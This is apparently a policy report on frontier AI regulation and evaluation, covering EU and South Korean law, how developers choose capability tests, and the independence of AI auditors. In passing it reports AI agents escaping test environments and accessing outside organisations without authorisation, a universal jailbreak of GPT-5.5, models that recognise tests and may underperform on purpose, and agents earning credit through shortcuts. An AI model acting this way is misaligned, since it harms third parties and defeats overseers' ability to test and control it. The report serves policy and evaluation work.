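The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others build smaller models, to which the Safety and Security chapter may never apply. Elon Musk's xAI signed only that chapter. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the Commission's list either.

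The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that a company outside the Code has the same duties under Article 55 but has to show by other means that it meets them. The FAQ doesn't prescribe a method, but the Commission's guidelines suggest a gap analysis, in which the provider goes through the Code's measures and explains how its own achieve the same result. In practice, even companies that rejected the Code are then measured against it. A non-signatory could, for example, use its own risk categories instead of the Code's four, but it should be ready to explain why its testing would still catch a model that could help with a large cyberattack.

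Signatories benefit from what the Commission calls increased trust. Christoph notes that non-signatories can expect more requests for information and must answer them in greater detail. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines. These advantages give companies a reason to sign, but they would weaken the system if the AI Office accepted a signature instead of checking compliance.

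### Enforcement since August 2026

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for the first year. A model that was already on the market by that date generally has until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor. During the first year, the AI Office discussed risk assessments with providers in "technical compliance dialogues". The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these talks as still the first tool of choice, with formal powers reserved for cases that talks do not resolve.

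The AI Office first used those powers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained them. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent formal requests to providers of general-purpose models, with added questions about Article 55 for those whose models pose systemic risk. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the news site Euractiv that the questions covered how companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give external evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

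Not every provider received a request in August, because the Commission was already in close contact with some of them. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment over the summer and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and how an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. After these incidents, both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

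The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirmed the requests on 25 November. The Commission asked both companies about every containment breach by a model, whether the EU was affected, and how they had changed their risk assessments and safety practices as a result. The panel, made up of independent experts who advise on enforcement, contributed some of the questions. Uuk (2026) adds in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

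The companies may be able to argue that the Act does not cover these incidents. It excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this puts testing outside the Commission's authority. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same question about models that escape a test environment. But Article 55 lists development among the sources of systemic risk that providers must assess. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions either, though the Act's definition of that term seems to be written for planned trials. The Commission's position would be stronger if the escaped agents ran on models already on sale in the EU.

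OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the Code, which commits them to managing risk during development as well as after release. A voluntary commitment cannot enlarge the Commission's legal powers, but it would make it awkward for either company to argue that its tests are outside the Commission's authority. A ruling that the Act does not cover laboratory tests would leave a serious gap, since some of the most dangerous behaviour may appear before a model goes on sale.

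If answers are unsatisfactory, the Commission can use stronger powers, which range from conducting its own evaluation of a model to taking it off the market. Before it orders measures, it can hold a structured dialogue with the provider and make any promises the provider offers legally binding. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, points out that the Commission can also fine a company for a misleading answer or for refusing access to a model. According to Euractiv, a company that does not answer at all first receives a second request and risks a fine only if it ignores that one too.

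So far the public record consists mainly of questions. In November a group of civil society organisations, researchers and two members of the European Parliament wrote to EU leaders, asking that the Commission follow these questions with evaluations and, where necessary, market removal and fines. Their main complaint, as Uuk summarises it, is that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check such claims, including how much compute a company used and what its evaluations found. Checking them takes staff, and Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. Christoph cites a recommendation to have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

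### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, also imposes safety duties directly, but it uses the higher American compute figure. The duties apply to AI systems trained with at least 10^26 operations. The government set this threshold by decree, together with further conditions on how advanced and risky the system is. The company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act leaves the specifics to the ministry and does not name any tests or require adversarial testing or an outside evaluator. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. More detail on testing could come from abroad, since South Korea and the EU both belong to an international network that, as Christoph notes, is developing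 shared approaches to evaluation.

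## Choosing what to test when the law names no test

A developer covered by any of these laws still has to decide what to test. Even the EU's Code, the most detailed of the texts, specifies four risks and a procedure but no test or score. Companies and government institutes have developed a fairly common series of steps for turning a legal phrase such as "catastrophic risk" into a measurement. Most of their published advice covers how to run a test well and leaves the developer to choose the test and the score that should delay a release.

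### From a risk to a decision

The developer starts with a list of risks, and California's SB 53 provides a rough one. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

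These categories are too broad to test directly. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, describes how companies narrow them through threat modeling. Specialists write out how a harm could happen, drawing on past attacks and on what they expect models to be able to do. For example, they might describe a small criminal group that wants to shut down a hospital's computers and can get into one machine, but has nobody with the skill to spread to the rest of the network. The Forum calls a missing skill of this kind a bottleneck. The developer can then test whether the model, starting from one machine, can take over a simulated hospital network without human help.

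*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that a model's failure on a stand-in task is reassuring only if nobody could cause the harm without being able to do that task. If attackers could get the same result by tricking an employee into handing over an administrator's password, a model that fails the network test might still help them.

Next, the developer sets the level of performance that would matter. Companies often base it on a comparison with human experts. If a novice working with the model does much worse than an expert on the key tasks, they conclude that the bottleneck still holds. This relies on a judgment that people well below expert level pose no serious danger, and the Forum suggests a safety margin where evidence is thin. The developer should also write the level down before testing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and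 Science, a group of ten governments including the EU, treats agreeing the method and objectives in advance as best practice in its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). A company that sets the level after seeing the results, with a launch date approaching, will find it easier to explain away a high score.

Companies usually start with the tests that take the fewest resources. A company may first compare the new model with an older one that it already considers safe. If the new model is stronger, the company tests it for the bottleneck skills. If the model has those too, the company may simulate a large part of an attack from start to finish. According to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the French National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security recommends first settling which decision the result will inform when time is short. A test is a poor use of limited time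 if the company would release the model whatever the score.

The testers then try to bring out everything the model can do, which is called elicitation. A low score counts as evidence of safety only if the testers tried at least as hard as the attackers in the scenario would. If the model reaches the level, the company adds safeguards, runs a more realistic test or holds the model back.

### Question sets, agent tasks and attacks on safeguards

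Question sets are the cheapest kind of test. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, consists of expert-written questions about problems in virology laboratories, and a computer can put them to a model in hours. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that frontier models outperform experts on several biology benchmarks. Question sets are more useful for ruling out danger from a weak model than for showing that a strong one is dangerous. A model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to be much help in a laboratory, but a model that can answer them may still fail to help a beginner complete the work.

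Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal and let it work through many steps. UK AISI runs models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for attack exercises. These tests come closer to real misuse, but their results depend heavily on how much computation the testers allow. They also depend on the harness, the software that gives the model its tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry.

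OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how UK AISI's safeguard red-teaming found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single method that got harmful cyber content out of the model across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. The finding is about the safeguards OpenAI gave the testers to attack. Measuring how much damage someone could do with the answers requires capability tests.

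Human uplift trials measure that more directly. Researchers divide people into groups at random, give one group a model, and compare how well the groups do at a task.

### A trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues ran the largest such trial in a physical biology laboratory. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to work through five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Half could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Nobody gave the participants instructions or told them which materials to use, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

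The main measure was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The AI group did better at cell culture, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, but this fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also went further in most of the steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all five tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times.

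Hong and colleagues found that AI made no statistically significant difference, but a safety team should not read this as proof that the models gave no help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one.

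The participants also struggled to use the models well. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. More practiced users might have gained more. The models are also well over a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. A developer cannot cite the trial to clear a 2026 model. It could repeat the trial, but that would take eight weeks, twice the 20 business days that the EU Code's drafters consider appropriate for most evaluations.

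The gap between high benchmark scores and poor laboratory results is probably the most useful finding for anyone choosing tests. A company that relied on virology questions would have overestimated how much these models helped novices. The same questions might better predict how much the models would help a trained biologist, who would know what to ask and could spot a wrong answer.

### What a run of failures proves

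Suppose the developer in the hospital example runs its model against the simulated network 60 times and it fails every time. The true success rate could still be above zero. If the model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)^60. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p ≈ 4.9%

Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. After n attempts with no successes, the upper limit is about 3/n, which here is 3/60, or 5%.

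Real attackers can try more than once. At a 5% success rate, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

A model that fails in all 60 test attempts could still get an attacker who tries ten times into the network two times in five. To be 95% confident that such an attacker would succeed less than 5% of the time, the developer would need to see about 585 failures in a row.

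This arithmetic treats every attempt as an independent draw from the same pool. If the 60 attempts are really ten tries at each of six networks, and some networks are beyond the model while others are not, the developer has learned about only six networks. If the model fails on all six, up to 39% of such networks could still be vulnerable. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), addresses this kind of problem. NIST applied its method to 22 models on three benchmarks, estimating how hard each question was and the uncertainty about performance on questions outside the set.

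A low success rate can still be dangerous if attempts are cheap. At a 5% success rate, an attacker needs 20 tries on average. If each costs $50 in computing, a successful break-in costs about $1,000, which is cheap for a criminal group. OpenAI therefore recommends reporting the expected cost per success. The same 5% would be less alarming for a biological task if every attempt took months and required a laboratory.

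### How tests mislead

Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. METR (2024), an evaluation organization that specializes in testing AI agents, described its elicitation guidelines as reasoned guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation with them. Evidence of how much elicitation effort matters has since improved. OpenAI reports that when UK AISI raised the limit on its cyber ranges from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest limit. Any score from that test is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. GPT-5.5 also did better on OpenAI's own cyber ranges when the harness condensed earlier work to help the model keep track of it.

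Testers can also tune too much. If they try 30 prompts on the same questions and report the best score, part of that score is luck. The International Network recommends setting aside questions that nobody uses until the final run. With a 200-question benchmark, testers might use four for exploration and 146 for improving their prompts, then report the score on the remaining 50. Using fewer questions makes the score less precise, since a score of 50% on 50 questions has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

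Some benchmarks have become so easy that they no longer separate strong models. The EvalEval Coalition (2026), a group of evaluation researchers, examined 60 text benchmarks from major developers' technical reports and found high or very high saturation in 29 of them. This is a serious problem when a company wants to skip outside testing by showing that its new model is no more capable than an old one, because both could score 98% and still differ greatly in capability.

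Test questions also leak into training data, and a model that has seen the answers scores higher than it should. If an older model saw the answers to a test for a dangerous skill and a newer one did not, the newer one may look no more capable even if it is. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, keeps some tasks entirely private and compares models' scores on them with their scores on the tasks it shares. It also puts marker strings in its tests so that it can find copies on the internet.

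A task can be impossible for any model to complete because it is broken, for example by a missing file. UK AISI's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* requires people who build agent tests for it to show that a person or a frontier model has completed at least one sample. The opposite problem is a shortcut that earns a model credit for work it did not do. METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long a human would take. Its estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about six after reviewers removed the successes that came from shortcuts.

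#### Models that recognize a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would in use. It could hide a dangerous skill if it expected a high score to delay its release, or refuse a harmful request it would otherwise carry out.

Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, looked for the first of these in GPT-5.5. As OpenAI describes the test, Apollo put the model in a situation where high scores might lead its developers to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still scored between 99.6% and 100%. But in 52% of samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with 0% of samples without the threat. The threat seems to have made the situation look like a test, so the high scores are weaker evidence of what the model would do if it believed the consequences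 were real.

In August 2026 the nonprofit laboratory Transluce reported that frontier models adapt to the person they think they are talking to. It kept the tasks the same and changed the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously and reasoned longer with people who appeared to work at AI companies. Older models sometimes mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that, according to the head of Transluce, this is no longer visible in newer models.

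Both findings affect how much an assessor can infer from a reasoning record that shows no sign of test awareness. The International Network advises evaluators to report any awareness that a model expresses, and warns that a model may be aware of a test without expressing it. Nobody has a reliable way to measure unexpressed awareness. An assessor who finds no sign of awareness should therefore report only that none was found, and give more weight to tests that resemble ordinary use.

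### Standards that exist so far

Developers looking for a standard will find many documents, but none sets a pass mark for a dangerous capability. In the EU, these documents may still help show what counts as the state of the art.

NIST has published the most detailed American guidance. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026, with practices for setting objectives, running benchmarks and reporting results. The draft was open for comment until 31 March. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation wrote it and plans guidance on other kinds of evaluation. The center's predecessor, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, had already issued drafts on managing the risk of deliberate misuse, listed as AI 800-1 on its *Guidelines* (2024) page.

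NIST also tests models itself under a voluntary program, scoring them all the same way on data their developers have not seen. But Defense One (2026) reports that the first tasks are image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, which have little to do with the catastrophic risks that the state laws address.

The International Network's document builds on NIST's draft and is the most practical guide for a new assessor. It leaves out red-teaming, human uplift studies and most of the problems specific to agent tasks, so it helps most with the tests that give the weakest evidence of real danger.

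ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how a company manages AI. The company sets policies, assigns responsibility, assesses risks and reviews its own performance, and an outside body can certify that it does so. A regulator could learn something about the company's organization from a certificate, but not whether its model can break into a hospital's computer systems.

In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published AEF-1, which Transluce's *Governance* page describes as a standard and checklist. It covers the conditions an evaluator needs, such as adequate access, control over its own analysis and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's conflict-of-interest rules are full of loopholes. Even without those loopholes, two evaluators could both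 meet the standard while testing models for entirely different skills.

The Frontier Model Forum's reports come closest to explaining how to choose tests and thresholds. They describe what the Forum's member companies do, so a developer that follows them is adopting the industry's current practices. In its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Forum asked NIST to include separate guidance on advanced general-purpose models in the broader testing standard it was planning.

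| Document | Subject | What it prescribes |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-1 (draft) | Managing misuse risk | Process |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Automated benchmarks | Process |
| NIST's voluntary testing program | Image analysis, at first | Tests, but none for catastrophic risks |
| International Network guidance | Automated benchmarks | Process |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Company management of AI | Process |
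| AEF-1 | Working conditions for outside evaluators | Process |
| Frontier Model Forum reports | Risk assessment at frontier companies | Process, with example tests and ways of choosing thresholds |

Developers also leave gaps when they report the tests they chose. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. None of the three fully met the standard, though each included useful details that the others left out.

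### Declaring the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a rule that would work without an agreed list of tests. Developers would publish and justify each assumption behind their safety conclusions, and outside experts would review the justifications. If the experts found them inadequate, or if the tests showed unacceptable danger, development would have to stop.

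For a model that already exists, they identify three main assumptions: that the developer has thought of all the relevant threats, that the test tasks are good stand-ins for the dangerous ones, and that the testers brought out the model's full abilities. They think a developer might justify these when the worry is human misuse, because testers can study what attackers know and give themselves better access than attackers have. They see no current way to justify the third assumption when the worry is a model acting on its own, since it might use methods no human tester has thought of, or underperform on purpose.

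Predictions about future models need further assumptions. A common plan is to watch for early warning signs and pause when they appear, which works only if the signs appear well before the dangerous ability. Suppose a company tests at 2 × 10^25 operations and again at 4 × 10^25. If the warning sign appears at 3 × 10^25 and the dangerous ability at 3.5 × 10^25, the second test will find both at once. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can yet predict the size of the gap between the two.

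The mandatory halt is the hardest part of the proposal to accept. Developers say they cannot currently justify several of the assumptions, so a strict version of the rule could stop frontier development immediately. Supporters of a pause may welcome that, but a legislature that wants testing without a pause would have to weaken the rule.

The disclosure part could stand alone, and others have recommended something similar. OpenAI wants evaluators to report the claim they are testing, the harness and budget they used, and their checks for misleading results. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that they state what risk a test addresses and what kind of user it represents. OpenAI has a stake in how outsiders test its models, but its advice to test harder would tend to reveal more of their dangerous abilities.

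For the company with 60 failed break-ins, such a list might include the assumptions that its simulated network resembles a real hospital's, that attackers would give up after a few tries, that they would use no more computing than the testers did, and that the model was not holding back. An outside reviewer could then ask for results with more computing. If the model was still getting further through the network when its tokens ran out, the reviewer would have good reason to reject the assumption about computing, even with no successful attacks.

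## Choosing an independent and competent assessor

After deciding what to test or which promises an auditor must check, a developer has to find someone outside the company to do the work. Few organizations understand frontier models well enough, and those that do tend to be close to the developers, who control their access to the models and employ their friends and former colleagues. Illinois and California have written rules limiting how close assessors can be to developers. California is also setting up a scheme to register AI auditors and another to designate some of them as experts.

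### Who can do the work now

Most outside organisations with relevant experience test models. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release in 2026. Apollo Research looks for deception in models, and Transluce studies how models change their behaviour with different users. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also test models, but they answer to governments, and a developer cannot simply hire them.

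*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, which discusses early tests of GPT-4, says METR had not meant to claim it had audited anything. Its work has since moved closer to auditing. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR's first Frontier Risk Report involved examining the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. METR's *Updates* also list reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and a three-week attempt by one staff member to defeat Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents. These projects examine a company's safeguards but don't check whether it obeyed a statute.

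Accounting firms, by contrast, know how to sample records, interview staff and find out whether the person who was supposed to approve a decision did so. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* compares the coming AI audits to the work KPMG and Deloitte do on company accounts. Consultancies such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI systems for clients. Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) that many evaluations measure only performance and ignore how often a model writes insecure software or how much its answers vary.

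Illinois has left room for both kinds of organization. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that the auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists, though one that hired its first specialist for this audit might not have the required experience. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, would require more. He told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because nobody can audit a role they don't understand.

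| Assessor | Main experience | Obstacle to auditing for Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Testing agents; reviewing developers' risk reports and monitoring | Little experience of checking legal compliance |
| Apollo Research | Testing for deception | The same; it also offers a monitoring product that clients might use |
| Transluce | Research on model behaviour | Little experience of checking legal compliance |
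| Government institutes | Testing models before release | They do not work for hire |
| Accounting firms | Auditing accounts and internal controls | They need outside experts on frontier models |
| AVERI | Designing standards for AI audits | It does not mainly intend to be an auditor |

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, launched the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he writes that its purpose is to make audits possible and give companies reasons to have them.

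### How much work the laws create

In February 2025, METR's list of companies with published safety policies for frontier models had eight names: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Some of these companies may not meet the Illinois tests of compute and revenue, and the list may omit others that do, but eight is a reasonable first estimate of the number covered.

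Demand for assessors depends much more on what the laws require than on the number of companies. Massachusetts legislators are considering a bill that would require a yearly compliance audit and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk about every four months, according to *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026). The EU's Code, by default, requires an outside evaluation of each systemic risk in each new model. The table estimates the work, assuming one compliance audit would satisfy both Illinois and Massachusetts. The team sizes and durations of the American work are guesses, and the 20-day figure comes from the Code.

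| Duty | Assumed work for eight developers in a year | Staff-years |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | 8 audits × 6 people × 3 months | 12 |
| Massachusetts evaluations, if enacted | 24 evaluations × 6 people × 2 months | 24 |
| EU external evaluations | 24 models × 4 risks × 3 people × 20 working days | 26 |

The total is 62 staff-years, and AVERI's budget gives a rough idea of the cost. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years. The full $13 million comes to about $464,000 per staff-year. At that rate, 62 staff-years would cost about $29 million a year, excluding the computing needed to run the tests. METR alone raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

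The main obstacle is therefore probably a shortage of qualified people, not money. If four developers released models in the same month, the EU evaluations alone would require 48 specialists at once, with knowledge of biology, cyberattacks, persuasion and loss of control. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas whose courses teach some of the skills auditors need, told Irwin that very few people are even asking the necessary technical and governance questions. Some of those people work for the companies that need auditing, and independence rules may exclude others who used to work for them.

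### What counts as independent

Illinois focuses on financial ties between the auditor and the developer. It bars fees that depend on the findings, and neither party may hold a financial interest, such as shares, in the other. Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a May version of the bill, also requires the report to name the people who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. The ban on financial interests refers to the auditor as an organization, so it does not clearly cover an employee of the auditor who still owns shares from an earlier job at the developer.

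*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), the full text of the bill, allows an independent verification organization (IVO) to charge "reasonable market rates" as long as payment does not depend on the result. The state must also consider whether an applicant's operations and management are independent of the companies it assesses, and whether it is free from their control when it reaches its conclusions.

California's second law, AB 1405, goes furthest. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars a registered auditor from taking a client if any financial, business, employment "or other interest or relationship" would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. It also bars auditors from auditing their own work. If Apollo Research had installed and run its monitoring product for a developer, this rule would probably prevent it from auditing that developer's monitoring.

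| Rule | Illinois audit | SB 813 designation | AB 1405 registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial interest in the client | Prohibited in either direction | The state considers how the assessor manages conflicts | Prohibited if likely to impair independence |
| Payment that depends on the result | Prohibited | Prohibited | Not expressly mentioned |
| Former employees of the client | No ban | No specific rule | Barred for 12 months if they worked on the subject of the audit |
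| Taking a job with the client | No ban | No specific rule | Prohibited during the audit |
| Auditing one's own work | No specific rule | No specific rule | Prohibited |
| Changing auditors periodically | Not required | Not required | Not required |

METR shows why the difference in wording matters. It relies on donations, has a policy on conflicts of interest, and says it takes no money from frontier labs, but several developers give it access and computing tokens. It would probably pass a purely financial test, although a strict reader might ask about the value of the tokens.

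Its critics worry more about personal connections. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the OpenAI incident at Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation had ended. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to step aside. AB 1405's reference to other relationships could cover a marriage or a close friendship, but the Illinois ban on financial interests probably would not.

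AI companies and safety officials answer that the field has always been small and that former lab employees are well suited to evaluating models. That is a good reason to let former employees test models in general, but a weak reason to have them evaluate their recent colleagues' work, because an assessor can often assign someone else.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from the industrial state of Gujarat in India. Some polluting plants there had to commission a yearly environmental audit from a private firm, which the plant chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement, which the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator.

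The economists studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and assigned 233 of them at random to the new system. They chose an auditor at random for each of these plants, a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, and independent technical staff repeated the auditor's measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

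Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, but the repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people.

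The plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move a plant from the median to about the 42nd percentile. The reductions came mostly from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it had accurate readings.

The experiment supports changing who chooses and pays AI auditors, because the Illinois audit has the same basic structure as Gujarat's old system. The developer picks the auditor and can pick another the following year. Illinois prohibits making payment depend on the result, but an auditor still knows it could lose the next year's contract if its report is harsh.

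Other features carry over less well. The researchers could repeat a smokestack measurement and compare the two numbers, but whether a developer has "substantially complied" with its framework is a judgment on which two honest auditors could disagree. A second team could still recheck facts, such as whether the company ran the tests it promised and whether a sample of results matches the logs. If that took a fifth of the work of the eight Illinois audits, it would need about 2.4 staff-years, or about $1.1 million at AVERI's cost.

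Random assignment also needs a pool of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had one, but frontier AI may have only a handful of suitable organizations, some with conflicts of interest that prevent them from auditing particular developers. The Gujarat experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each would achieve alone. Re-checks are probably the easiest of these changes to adopt with so few assessors, since a second team needs to review only some of the work.

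### Who picks, who pays and who answers for mistakes

Current laws do not assign assessors to developers. Developers hire their own auditors in Illinois and engage their own evaluators under the EU's Code. A state could instead assign assessors from an approved list. California's SB 813 may eventually produce such a list, but the law does not let the state assign assessors from it.

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) described talks between leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that polices American stockbrokers. Such a body could stop an individual developer from shopping for a lenient tester. But if the developers funded and governed it,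 it would not be independent of the industry as a whole unless a public authority supervised it closely. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models. Competitors would have a motive to find faults, but also to exaggerate them and copy what they saw.

Payment is easier to reform. Illinois already makes large developers share the state's administrative costs, and it could collect audit fees the same way and pay the auditor itself. Assessors funded by donations, such as METR, do not rely on their clients' money, but they depend on donors who have their own views. Fortune reports that AVERI's supporters include an AI insurance company and current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers. According to Curi, some evaluators have also faced criticism for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long warned of catastrophic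 risks from AI.

Even an assessor that takes no money needs the developer's cooperation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported in October that six METR employees now work inside Anthropic's offices under an arrangement that lets the company require some redactions. Gyges objects that Anthropic can also end the arrangement. A legal right of access, as in the Illinois audit, would protect an assessor against being shut out better than any rule about fees.

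Rotation rules limit familiarity between auditors and clients by requiring a change of auditor after a set period. American law requires the lead partner on a public company's financial audit to change after five years, while the EU generally requires a new audit firm after ten. There are so few AI assessors that changing organizations could mean replacing a competent assessor with a worse one. Changing only the lead assessor would be more practical, but Illinois doesn't require either kind of rotation.

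California's legislators weakened a cooling-off rule for auditors who want to work for their clients. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes a version that barred auditors from accepting a job with a client for a year after an audit. The enacted law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while the audit is under way, so an auditor could apply to the company days after signing a favorable report. A year's wait would make it harder for a developer to reward a lenient auditor with a well-paid job, although it might also deter some good candidates from becoming auditors.

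The Illinois fines apply to developers, not to auditors that make mistakes. Under AB 1405, California can remove an auditor from its registry and refer it to the attorney general. Beyond that, auditors mainly risk ordinary lawsuits and damage to their reputations. The Transparency Coalition points to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's accounts, as proof that one case of fraud can destroy an auditor. But Enron's investors lost their money before Arthur Andersen collapsed, and an AI auditor's error might likewise surface only after a serious accident.

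### California's two schemes for auditors

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 in September 2026. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, began as a liability bill. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the 2025 version would have presumed a developer not liable for harm, unless the person suing rebutted that presumption, if a private body designated by the attorney general had certified its model. A later version would have created a state commission on AI safety and directed the state to develop minimum and more advanced standards. Legislators removed both provisions on 24 August 2026, as the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, acknowledged in a letter to McNerney (BSA, 2026).

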